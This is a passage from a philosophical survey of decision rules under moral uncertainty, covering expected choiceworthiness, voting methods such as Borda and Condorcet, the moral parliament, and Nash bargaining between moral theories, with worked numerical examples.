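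A critic therefore has to reject one of the conditions. Riedener thinks Completeness is the most doubtful. Perhaps neither a certain successful musician's life nor a certain successful lawyer's is better than the other. The two lives are plausibly not equal either, because if they were, one more good concert would make the musician's life better than the lawyer's, and it plausibly does not. Comparisons between theories may be imprecise in the same way, for instance between a gain in beauty on a theory that values only beauty and a gain in welfare on a theory that values only welfare.

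Imprecision of this sort only limits the result. Riedener extends the argument with theorems that do not assume Completeness, so an agent can leave some pairs of options unranked. A more radical critic denies that differences on separate theories can be compared at all. In her view, one option is better than another overall only when it is at least as good on every theory. She therefore has no advice about the three-option case, because each option there is best or second best on one theory and beaten on the other. Riedener accepts that the theorem would be of little use if she were right.

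Independence is the condition that someone cautious about moral risk would reject. Suppose Jane averages the square roots of the scores, so that a gain on a value system counts for more when the option scores low on it. A then gets 0.6 and C gets 0.4. A fair coin toss between them has an expected score of 0.5 on each value system, which gives it a square-root average of about 0.71, so she prefers the toss to A. This violates independence, which requires that if A is better than C, a gamble that may give her C instead of A is not better than A for certain.

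Riedener thinks that preferences like Jane's lose much of their appeal once people see this conflict. She could reply that the toss at least gives each value system a chance. That reply would be good if she owed something to both value systems, as she might to two people, but it is less clear that she owes a fair chance to a theory that may be false.

Sepielli has objected that definitions like Riedener's assume what they are meant to prove, namely that one should maximise expected value. Riedener answers that the definition only sets the constants, and that the conditions themselves rule out cautious rules like Jane's. This seems right, but the theorem settles only the form of Jane's rule. She still has to find the value of *k*, and she can meet every condition and choose A, B or C, depending on how much a unit of value system 2 counts.

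### Compromise instead of the best gamble

Under MEC, an agent may have to give everything to one side even when she is far from certain. Suppose that Jane can divide her fortune in any proportion, that the value of a donation is proportional to its size, and that her two theories have equal stakes. If she has a credence of 0.6 in the theory that favours deworming pills and 0.4 in the other, she should give everything to deworming pills. Her expected score is then 0.60, compared with 0.52 if she divides the money 60:40.

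Kaczmarek and colleagues think a donor who is uncertain between moral theories should divide her money among them in proportion to her credences. They point to Open Philanthropy, which divided the money it gave away for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna among several "worldviews". In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd, one of Kaczmarek's colleagues, discusses a donor with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. He finds a 60:40 split intuitive and argues that no existing theory of moral uncertainty recommends it.

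A defender of MEC can explain some of this intuition. Each extra pound often does less good as a charity receives more money. If Jane were each charity's only donor and every doubling of her gift added the same amount of value, MEC would itself recommend a 60:40 split. This may help to justify the practice of very large donors, but it gives little reason to split a gift that is small compared with the charities' budgets, because such a gift will hardly affect how much good the next pound does.

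A more general reply compares moral doubt with factual doubt. Suppose Jane knew what mattered morally but thought it 60 per cent likely that the pills would achieve it and 40 per cent likely that the soup kitchens would. Dividing the money in proportion would lower the expected benefit, and she would have no reason to reserve a share for the less likely hypothesis. Kaczmarek and colleagues need to treat moral theories differently from factual hypotheses. They picture each theory as having a representative who takes part in the decision and can claim part of the money. Whether readers find this persuasive depends on whether they already think of theories as parties with claims or as rival answers to one question.

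The disagreement also arises when there is no money to divide. If option B scored 0.55 on each value system instead of 0.7, MEC would select A, which has an expected score of 0.60. Someone looking for a compromise could still prefer B because it scores more than half of the maximum on each value system. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining between theories inferior to MEC, while Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, tentatively reached the opposite conclusion.

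### Risk as a moral question

Jane could also reach the compromise by being cautious, without thinking that theories have claims. If she averages square roots, the weaker version of B scores about 0.74 and A only 0.6. Plain MEC does not allow such caution, because it treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 units as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 1.

Some philosophers think plain averaging is wrong even for factual doubt. Lara Buchak, for example, has defended a version of expected utility theory that allows for attitudes to risk. MacAskill and colleagues do not take sides, but they say that if her theory is right for factual doubt, the same adjustment should apply to moral doubt. Their analogy supports treating the two kinds of doubt alike, so it supports plain averaging for moral doubt only if plain averaging is right for factual doubt.

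This answer is harder to apply when the theories disagree about risk. Suppose an agent can save 45 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 100 people or nobody. She has equal credence in two theories, both of which value an outcome by the number of people saved. The gamble is worth as much as saving 50 people for certain on the first theory, but only 30 on the second, which is averse to risk.

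The agent can average in two ways. If she averages the scores that the whole gamble gets on each theory, its expected score is 40, and she should save the 45. If she uses the theories only to score the final outcomes, those outcomes score 100 or 0 on both theories, so the gamble's expected score is 50 and she should take it. Dietrich and Jabarian, in *Expected value under normative uncertainty*, call these approaches ex-ante and ex-post, and describe several hybrids between them.

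A good reason to prefer the ex-ante approach is that the ex-post approach would require the agent to take the gamble even if she were certain of the second theory, which ranks it lower. Riedener holds that someone who is certain of a theory should rank her options as that theory does.

But the ex-ante approach still averages the two theories' verdicts, 50 and 30, in a risk-neutral way. Neither theory's attitude to risking lives determines how cautious the agent should be about her doubt between the theories. She cannot copy her attitude to factual risk either, because she is unsure about that too. Riedener responds by restricting his theorem to theories that satisfy Independence, and he sees no reason for an agent whose theories all satisfy it to be especially cautious about moral doubt. That is reasonable for such an agent, but anyone who takes a risk-averse theory seriously needs a further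 argument for averaging.

### When theories supply less information

MacAskill and colleagues recommend MEC only when the agent has definite credences and her theories measure differences in comparable units. They compare this with a view one might take about factual doubt, on which a person should maximise expected value when she knows the probabilities, but choose the option with the least bad worst case when she has no idea what they are. In the same way, they think that the right rule for moral doubt depends on what the theories supply:

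| What the theories supply | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Sizes of differences, in comparable units | Maximise expected choiceworthiness |
| Sizes of differences, but no way to compare units | Rescale the theories so that their scores have equal variance, a measure of spread, and then maximise |
| Rankings only | Use the Borda rule, a voting method that awards points by position |

They would also use the Borda rule for a theory that only sorts options into permissible and impermissible. An agent may have credence in theories of several kinds at once, so they extend these rules into a general account that covers mixed cases.

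A simpler fallback is Tarsney's modification of My Favourite Theory, which uses MEC only within the most plausible group of comparable theories. MacAskill and colleagues object that the counting problem returns when an agent cannot compare any of her theories with each other, because each theory then forms its own group.

In the three-option case, the value systems' scores are equally spread out. If Jane could not compare their units and rescaled the scores by their spread over just these options, she would undo the multiplication by ten and choose B again. If the value systems only ranked the options, she would have no scores to rescale and would have to decide from the two rankings and her credences.

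## Voting and the moral parliament

William MacAskill proposed in 2016 that someone whose moral theories only rank options should treat those theories as voters, each with votes in proportion to her credence in it. Many elections also use only rankings, so there is no need to compare the strength of different voters' preferences. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had already suggested a more elaborate version, an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates who make deals before they vote.

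### Theories as voters

Some moral theories seem to offer only rankings. MacAskill and colleagues read Kant as holding that murder is worse than lying, and that lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but that it makes no sense to ask which difference is larger. Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that weighing rival theories against each other is meaningless, so people should follow the one most likely to be right.

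MacAskill and colleagues test that advice on Julia, a judge who is very confident that a murder suspect is innocent. If she acquits him, the crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she convicts him, the crowd will go home. If she orders a retrial, another court will acquit him later, when a riot is much less likely. She has credence in three theories:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
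|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | convict, retrial, acquit |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | retrial, acquit, convict |
| A theory of strict duties | 31% | acquit, retrial, convict |

Under My Favourite Theory, Julia should convict. None of her theories measures stakes, so the usual complaint that this rule ignores stakes does not apply. But the rule also ignores how each theory ranks the options below its first choice. A retrial is almost as likely as a conviction to be the best option, and Julia is certain that it is at least second best, so MacAskill and colleagues think she should order one.

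They recommend the *Borda rule*. An option gets one point from a theory for every option that the theory ranks lower, and the agent averages these points, weighted by her credence in each theory. (If a theory ranks some options equally, she also subtracts a point for every option that it ranks higher, so that the total is the same for each theory.) The retrial gets 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70.

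In the three-option case, each value system gives 2 points to its favourite, 1 to the next option and 0 to the last:

| | Value system 1 (weight 0.6) | Value system 2 (weight 0.4) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Option B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Option C | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

A wins, whereas B won when Jane could average the original scores. B cannot win outright here under any weights, because it always gets exactly 1 point and either A or C always gets at least that many. The rankings do not show how close B comes to the best option.

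### Pairwise contests

MacAskill and colleagues also consider *Condorcet methods*, a family of voting methods that they call the gold standard of voting theory. These methods compare the options two at a time. One option beats another if the agent thinks it is more likely to be the better of the two, and a Condorcet method selects an option that beats all the others, if there is one. For Julia, a retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. In the three-option case, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. The Borda rule and the Condorcet methods therefore agree in both cases.

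Condorcet methods and the Borda rule can disagree when an option wins all its contests narrowly. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to a tennis tournament in which one player beats everyone, but always in a final tiebreak. A second player loses to her by two points and beats everyone else by wide margins. A Condorcet method picks the first player, while the Borda rule, which adds up the margins, picks the second. MacAskill and colleagues find neither verdict obviously right.

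Sometimes no option beats all the others. For example, three theories can rank three options so that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The Simpson–Kramer method, a simple Condorcet method, then selects the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

MacAskill and colleagues' main argument against these methods concerns what happens when an agent changes her mind. They imagine a military commander who has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb a munitions factory, send her soldiers moderately armed without a strike, or arm them heavily. Each option would lead to a different mix of deaths. She then hears new arguments for the strictest of her five theories, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4, while her other credences shrink in proportion.

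| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | hospital, factory, no strike, heavy arms |
| Consequentialism that ignores enemy soldiers | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms, hospital, factory, no strike |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms, hospital, no strike, factory |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | factory, no strike, heavy arms, hospital |
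| Strict non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | no strike, heavy arms, factory, hospital |

Before the change, the Simpson–Kramer method selects heavy arms, whose worst defeat is by 4/16. Afterwards it selects the factory, whose worst defeat is by only 2/20. The commander has become more confident in the strict theory, but she now chooses an option that it ranks lower.

This violates a principle that MacAskill and colleagues call Updating Consistency, which they think any acceptable rule must satisfy. That seems right when an agent has only rankings and credences to go on. A result by the economist Hervé Moulin implies that every Condorcet method violates the principle in some cases. The Borda rule satisfies it. It first selects the hospital, which the strict theory ranks last, and then heavy arms, which that theory ranks second.

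Condorcet methods also leave voters few chances to gain by lying about their preferences. This matters in elections but not for the commander, because she knows how her own theories rank the options.

### Tarsney's objections to Borda

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, raises two objections to the Borda rule. One is that it seems to tacitly assume the measurements that ordinal theories lack. By awarding 2, 1 and 0 points, Jane treats B as exactly halfway between the best and worst options. If she had scored B at 0.5 on both value systems and maximised expected choiceworthiness, the totals would have been 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, half the Borda totals.

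A defender can answer that the points only count pairwise victories, so they don't measure the size of any gap. This explains where the points come from, but not why a large margin over one option should make up for a defeat by another, a question the tennis example was meant to leave open.

The other objection is that the result depends on which options one lists. Suppose Jane can also make gift B through a website that charges a slightly higher fee. Each value system ranks this copy just below B and above its own worst option. A now gets 1.8 points, B gets 2.0, the copy gets 1.0 and C gets 1.2, so adding the copy makes B win. If Jane instead added two slightly worse versions of C, C would win with 2.8 points, against 2.4 for A and 2.2 for B. She can therefore get any of the three answers, depending on which inferior options she lists.

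The problem also arises outside moral uncertainty. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, finds the Borda rule implausibly sensitive to near-copies of an option and to options that are worse for everybody than some other option.

MacAskill's solution gives each option a size, so that several versions of an option can share the size of one. An option's score is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. This works for the three versions of C, since A wins again if each has a third of the size of one option. It does not automatically work for B and its copy. If each has half the size of one option, B still wins, by 0.5 to 0.4, and A wins only if the copy's share is less than 0.4. Tarsney doubts that any natural way of setting the sizes would keep the rule from being implausibly sensitive to irrelevant facts about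 the situation.

Tarsney prefers a Condorcet method, the *McKelvey uncovered set*. If there are no pairwise ties, one option covers another when it beats that option and everything that option beats. The agent may choose any option that nothing covers. In the commander's case, this rule at first excludes only going without a strike, which the strict theory ranks first. After she becomes more confident in that theory, the rule excludes only the factory, which the theory ranks third. MacAskill's objection therefore does not apply to this case, though Tarsney claims only that his rule *mostly* avoids it.

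The rule also has drawbacks. It often permits several options, and when three theories rank three options in rotation, it permits all three. When there are only two theories, the less probable one has no influence, because the more probable one wins every pairwise contest. Jane should therefore choose A, for the same reason as under My Favourite Theory. Adding copies of B or C cannot change this result, but neither can any discovery about how good B is.

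### Bostrom's parliament

The methods above reach an answer by counting each theory's ranking. *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (Bostrom 2009) sketches a method in which bargaining comes before the vote. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Bostrom, who was working on the idea with Ord, called it a kind of metaphor and did not think it was exactly correct.

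Through bargaining, a theory's delegates can win on the issues that matter most under their theory by giving way on others, even if they are few. In Bostrom's example, someone has 90 per cent credence in egoism, the view that one should pursue only one's own good, and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. He might give part of his income to research on existential risks, such as human extinction, and otherwise live selfishly. Each delegate compares issues only by the standards of their own theory, so nobody has to compare the stakes under egoism with the stakes under utilitarianism.

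However, the delegates will not bargain under ordinary majority voting if one theory has 51 of the 100 seats. Its delegates can win every vote by themselves, so the other 49 have nothing to offer them. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, has an example that shows what this costs. An agent faces two choices at once. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to reduce existential risks or to help local people in need. Her two theories value the four combinations as follows:

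| | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce existential risks | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce existential risks | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help local people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help local people | −10 | 10 |

The second combination is nearly the best on both theories. But if the utilitarian theory has 51 per cent of the agent's credence, its delegates can force through the first combination, which is worth 10 to them. They would lose 1 by accepting the second. The common-sense delegates would gain 19 from the second, but they have no way to compensate the utilitarian delegates for their loss.

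Bostrom would remedy this by having the delegates act as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Without a deal, the utilitarian delegates now expect a 51% chance of 10 and a 49% chance of −10, for an average of 0.2. The common-sense delegates expect an average of −0.2. Both groups do far better by agreeing on the second combination, which is worth 9 to each.

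### Newberry and Ord's procedure

The fullest version of the parliament comes from Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They call the lottery *proportional chances voting*, and their procedure has five steps:

1. The agent gives each theory seats in proportion to her credence in it.
2. She uses common sense to decide which motions to put before the parliament and which options each motion includes.
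3. The delegates negotiate. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options or agree to support a compromise.
4. Each delegate votes for one option in each motion, believing that every option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes.
5. The agent holds no lottery. She takes the option with the most votes.

The supposed lottery in the fourth step gives small parties something to trade. A party with 10 seats controls a tenth of the probability, so even a party with a large majority gains by persuading those 10 delegates to vote for an option the majority party dislikes less. Newberry and Ord do not want the agent to actually hold the lottery, because she might draw an option that almost every delegate opposes.

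In the three-option case, 60 delegates represent value system 1 and 40 represent value system 2. If they all vote for their favourites, the expected value is 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. Option B is worth 0.7 to both groups, so all 100 delegates vote for it and it wins.

The parliament would choose B even if B scored only 0.55 on each value system, although A would then maximise expected choiceworthiness. If one delegate from each group votes for their favourite, A or C, their two votes together give each group an even chance of its best and worst outcomes, which is worth 0.5. If both delegates switch to B, each group gets 0.55 instead. Forty such pairs can make this deal, leaving 20 votes for A and 80 for B. The groups' expected scores then rise from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.64 and 0.44. This is the kind of compromise that critics of maximising expected choiceworthiness want,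 and the delegates reach it without a common unit.

But B has the most votes, so the agent chooses it, and the larger group gets 0.55 instead of the 0.64 it expects. This is less than the 0.6 it expected without a deal, and much less than the 1 it would actually have got by refusing to bargain. Newberry and Ord say they are free to stipulate that the delegates don't know how the procedure really ends, but acknowledge that members of a real parliament would find out. The deception wrongs nobody if the delegates are imaginary, but a grants officer who treated her clients this way would be cheating the one with more weight.

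Choosing the option with the most votes can also let a minority's option win when the majority splits its vote, and the delegates' belief in a lottery makes this more likely. Suppose B is unavailable, A comes in two slightly different versions, and value system 1's 60 delegates divide evenly over which is better. Each version gets 30 votes, and C wins with 40, although all 60 rank it last. If these delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, they would unite behind one version to stop C. But they expect a lottery, in which splitting their votes would not reduce the combined chance of the two versions, so they have no reason to unite.

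Newberry and Ord claim that the parliament does not depend on how one counts theories, because delegates vote as individuals. That holds when all versions of a theory favour the same option, as in their example, but here a small disagreement within one camp lets the other win. A different final count, such as a pairwise vote, would prevent this, because either version of A would beat C by 60 to 40.

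### A computed parliament

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released software in 2024 that applies the idea of a moral parliament to charitable giving. The user gives seats to worldviews, chooses projects and selects a method for dividing a budget. The tool represents each worldview as a list of numbers, mostly between 0 and 1, for how much it matters who benefits, whether the beneficiaries exist yet, whether a project creates good or prevents harm, what kind of value the project produces and how risky it is. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, values justice and equity but not pleasure, and is highly averse to risk.

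The tool also contains 19 hypothetical projects, with estimates of what each would achieve and how likely it is to succeed. It combines these estimates with a worldview's numbers to calculate how strongly that worldview supports each project.

In one test, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. The researchers based the parliament roughly on a 2019 survey in which 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates had to divide a budget among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

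| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most delegates | Strongly favours preventing catastrophes |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Picks the division of money with the highest weighted average score | Funds shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked choice voting | Repeatedly eliminates the project with the fewest first places | Gives everything to shrimp welfare |
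| Approval voting | Picks the division that the most delegates find acceptable | Spreads the money, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace | Lets each worldview spend its own share | Spreads the money very widely |
| Nash bargaining | Starts from those shares and allows deals that benefit everyone | Almost the same as the moral marketplace |

The parliament was the same each time, so the change of method alone moved the money from a single project to a wide mixture. Some of the contrast, however, comes from how the researchers set up the methods. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains that delegates in approval voting choose between ways of dividing the budget, while those in ranked choice voting choose between single projects, so ranked choice voting has to give everything to one project. The default settings also assume that each extra pound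 does less good than the last, which favours spreading the money, but the researchers found the same general pattern without that assumption.

Approval voting may not be a good way to reach a compromise. In the tool, a delegate approves any division that she values at least 80 per cent as much as her ideal one. Because only approvals count, an option that 50 per cent of delegates find merely acceptable beats one that only 45 per cent approve, even if those 45 per cent think it is by far the best.

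Factual estimates can matter as much as the method. The Cassandra Fund, a hypothetical project, campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. With every worldview equally represented, it did badly under maximising expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the researchers multiplied its assumed scale by ten, the first two methods favoured it, but approval voting still did not. The researchers found it hard to agree on the numbers among themselves, and they warn that some worldviews, especially those centred on duties, may not fit the format. In a later exercise on animal charities, Rethink Priorities found that the Borda rule and ranked choice voting both selected shrimp, but offered the result only as a proof of concept.

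The software does not show how Newberry and Ord's parliament would vote. The software's delegates do not trade votes, and they make deals only under the Nash bargaining method, where Rethink Priorities found deals fairly rare.

### Is the parliament underspecified?

Greaves objects that Bostrom's description does not say how the delegates bargain or vote. Bostrom had admitted similar gaps in a comment reproduced in the online discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. He and Ord wanted to forbid blackmail among delegates but had no full account of what that ruled out, and they had not decided who would set the agenda.

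Newberry and Ord fill some of these gaps, but their own main example shows how much remains open. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her parliament has 100 delegates:

| Theory | Delegates | Permissible dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts | 30 | Linguine |
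| The welfare of all animals counts | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20 | Linguine or curry |

Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But the linguine looks at least as likely. The 70 delegates in the first two groups prefer it to the curry, and the 20 who oppose pork accept either. Only 10 delegates strongly object to it, and it is unclear what they could offer the rest to change their minds. Newberry and Ord concede that the example lacks the detail needed for a formal verdict. This weakens their suggestion that people may find using the parliament easier than calculating expected choiceworthiness.

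The verdict also depends on how many issues the parliament considers at once. If Kira asks only about tonight's dinner, the delegates have little to trade. A contributor to the online discussion describes an extreme case with a single choice between two options. One theory rates the first option slightly better, another rates it vastly worse, and the first theory is slightly more probable. With no compromise available and no other issue to trade on, the parliament chooses the first option regardless of how much is at stake.

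Other contributors suggested that the delegates might bargain before they know which choices will arise, or that the agent might add dummy motions she doesn't intend to carry out. Either change would give a minority something to trade, but the answer would then depend on which possible choices or dummy motions the agent included. A single session on every choice of a lifetime would give the delegates the most room for trade, but Newberry and Ord think it would be too complex to guide anyone, so they fall back on common sense.

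The parliamentary idea is flexible enough that Newberry and Ord can describe the main rival rules as parliaments too. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. Maximising expected choiceworthiness resembles a vote in which delegates honestly score every option and the highest total wins. Because the framework fits all of these rules, people can use it to compare them but not to choose between them. They can get advice only from specific versions, such as the one in which delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, and those versions have their own faults.

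Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the ideal parliament might be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government, though they see this as a challenge rather than a refutation. Greaves avoids this difficulty by replacing the debate and the vote with the Nash bargaining solution, a formula from economics for the deal bargainers should reach.

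## Bargaining between moral theories

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties could all gain from an agreement but would each prefer a different one. An economist describes one by listing the available options, each party's scores for them, and the *disagreement point*, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply this to moral uncertainty by giving each theory an imaginary representative who wants whatever the theory ranks highest. Jane should then do what the representatives would agree on. They don't vote, so she doesn't have to decide how to count votes or who sets the agenda.

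The representatives can also agree on a gamble, such as tossing a coin between two options. Each representative values a gamble at its expected score, so a theory's scores have to come from how it ranks gambles, as they do in the three-option case.

### Nash's solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed four conditions on the outcome of bargaining in good faith:

- *Scale invariance*: changing the zero or the unit of one party's scores does not change the agreement.
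- *Pareto optimality*: the parties do not pass up a Pareto improvement.
- *Symmetry*: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they end up with equal scores.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing an option that the parties would not have agreed on makes no difference.

Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare an option that gives two bargainers gains of 4 each with one that gives them 2 and 6. The total gain is 8 either way, but the products are 16 and 12, so the bargainers choose the equal gains.

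Symmetry suits parties of equal standing, but Jane has more credence in one theory than in the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore use an asymmetric version, in which her credences become exponents:

N(*O*) = *g*₁^*p*₁ × *g*₂^*p*₂ × … × *g*ₙ^*p*ₙ

where *p*ᵢ is her credence in theory *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the amount by which option *O* scores higher on that theory than the disagreement point does. Options that score below the disagreement point on any theory are out of the running. Dividing a theory into identical copies changes nothing, because *g*^0.3 × *g*^0.3 = *g*^0.6, so the rule passes the test that My Favourite Theory failed.

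Rival bargaining rules often replace the fourth condition. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1957 that a party who loses her best option may lower her aspirations and settle for less, even if the others would never have agreed to that option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the point has about as much force for moral theories as for people.

### The three-option case

Suppose that failure to agree would leave each value system with its worst available score, which is 0. Jane's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the products are as follows:

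| | Gain on value system 1 | Gain on value system 2 | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Option C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60:40 gamble between A and C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

B wins, and it still wins if Jane multiplies value system 2's scores by ten, because every product rises by the same factor (10^0.4, or about 2.5). B's product becomes 1.76. Under MEC, the same change made her switch from B to C. She can therefore use the Nash solution without knowing how a unit on one value system compares with a unit on the other.

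Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that B beats every other option and every gamble as long as the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, the agreement shifts towards the weightier theory's favourite option. If the first theory's weight is 0.75, for example, the representatives would agree on a gamble with a one-in-six chance of A and a five-in-six chance of B.

The formula also favours compromise when B is less attractive. With the weaker version of B, which scores 0.55 on each value system and loses to A under MEC, the representatives would agree to a lottery with a one-in-nine chance of A and an eight-in-nine chance of B.

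Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Like the square roots that a cautious Jane might average, logarithms make a further gain count for more when a theory has gained little. Suppose she has equal credence in two theories, and compares an option that gains 1.5 on both with one that gains 2 on the first and 1 on the second. If the theories' units are comparable, she is indifferent under MEC. The products are 1.5 and about 1.41, so the representatives choose the even option. This caution conflicts with the Independence condition in Riedener's argument for MEC, because a gamble between two options can have a higher product than either option alone.

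### What happens without an agreement

When two firms negotiate, there is usually a fact about what each will do if the talks fail. No such fact exists for imaginary representatives, and the choice of a disagreement point matters because a party with little to lose from failure can hold out for more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates:

- The *anti-utopia point* gives each theory the score of its worst available outcome.
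- The *random dictator point* is a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the agent's credence in it.
- An *outside default* is fixed independently of the theories' scores for the options. It might be doing nothing, or whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

In the three-option case, these lead to different agreements. For the third candidate, suppose if Jane does nothing, her bank will send the money to an overseas charity that scores 0.5 on value system 1 and 0 on value system 2.

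| Disagreement point | Scores without an agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia | 0 and 0 | B |
| Random dictator | 0.6 and 0.4 | B with an 88% chance, A with 12% |
| The bank's default | 0.5 and 0 | B with a 67% chance, A with 33% |

The bank's default helps value system 1 because that system's representative can tolerate a failure to agree and the other representative cannot. It is hard to see why this should matter morally, since a default's resemblance to what a theory recommends is no evidence for that theory. The random dictator point also favours value system 1, because Jane's higher credence in it then counts twice, once in the exponents and once in the lottery.

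The anti-utopia point avoids both problems but is sensitive to bad options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grants programme and is unsure whether only humans have moral status or all sentient creatures do. He has four applications:

| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
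| Local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The migraine research is worse than eradicating the disease on both views, so it should make no difference to his choice among the other three. Suppose he gives the two views equal credence, so that the exponents do not affect the order. Without the migraine application, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and eradication has the largest product of gains over them, 5 × 9 = 45. With the application, the worst scores are −50 and 0. Eradication's product is then 65 × 9 = 585, but that of cash transfers is 60 × 10 = 600, so adding an application that nobody would fund changes the winner from eradication to cash transfers.

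Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by taking each theory's worst score among only the Pareto optimal options, which excludes the migraine research. They choose the disagreement point to get good verdicts. This is a reasonable way to construct a bargaining theory, but it weakens the idea that the theory's advice to Jane is what bargainers would agree on.

### Lotteries between two options

Suppose B is unavailable and Jane has only A and C. A gamble that gives A with probability *q* and C otherwise scores *q* on value system 1 and 1 − *q* on value system 2. From the anti-utopia point, the product is *q*^0.6 × (1 − *q*)^0.4, which is highest when *q* is 0.6, so the solution is a lottery weighted by her credences. The random dictator point leads to the same lottery, because any alternative that is better for one theory is worse for the other.

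With an outside default, the representatives keep what the default would have given them and split the remainder 60:40. The bank's default gives value system 1 a score of 0.5. Its representative also gets 0.6 of the remaining 0.5, for a total of 0.8, so A has an 80 per cent chance.

The lottery is a poor answer when much more seems to be at stake under one theory than the other. The meat-eater with a 40 per cent credence that eating meat is as bad as cannibalism would have to use a lottery that let her eat meat 60 per cent of the time, and the odds would be the same if the supposed wrong were trivial. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can make the answer somewhat sensitive to stakes by letting the representatives bargain over several choices at once, but it then depends on which choices the agent groups together.

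### Staking the whole budget on a coin

When a donation's value is proportional to its size, maximising expected choiceworthiness cannot justify splitting it between causes unless they tie, but the Nash solution can. Measured from the anti-utopia point, a 60:40 split gives the two theories 60 and 40 per cent of their best possible scores, which yields the highest available Nash product.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise an objection to this apparent success. A weighted coin toss, with a 60 per cent chance that everything goes to the first cause and a 40 per cent chance that everything goes to the second, gives each theory the same expected score as the split. The formula therefore ranks the two equally, but a donor who wants to split her money probably would not be just as happy to toss for all of it, since one of her causes would then get nothing.

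One reply is that the difference disappears when many people follow the rule. If thousands of donors each toss a weighted coin, their combined giving will be very close to 60:40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a problem of coordination between donors, and that one should first ask what a single morally uncertain person ought to do. The reply also does not work for a donor who gives so much that other donors' coin tosses could not balance hers. Lloyd instead says he is not sure he finds the coin toss implausible.

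The split beats the coin toss if the theories are risk-averse, or if each extra pound does less good than the last, though MEC may then recommend splitting too. The objection seems right about the formula, which protects a theory against a low *expected* score, whereas the donor wanted to be sure that each cause would get something.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt counted this against bargaining and tentatively judged it inferior to at least one version of MEC, which rescales the theories so that their scores have equal spread. In the version published in 2024, they no longer take sides. They find that both approaches have many of the advantages people hoped to get from a moral parliament, and they leave open which is better.

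### The moral marketplace

Under Kaczmarek and colleagues' *Moral Marketplace Theory*, each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory, and may spend it without anyone's permission. Representatives can make contracts with each other, but only if both gain. The disagreement point is the outcome if each spends her share as she likes. Plant described an early form of this idea in 2022.

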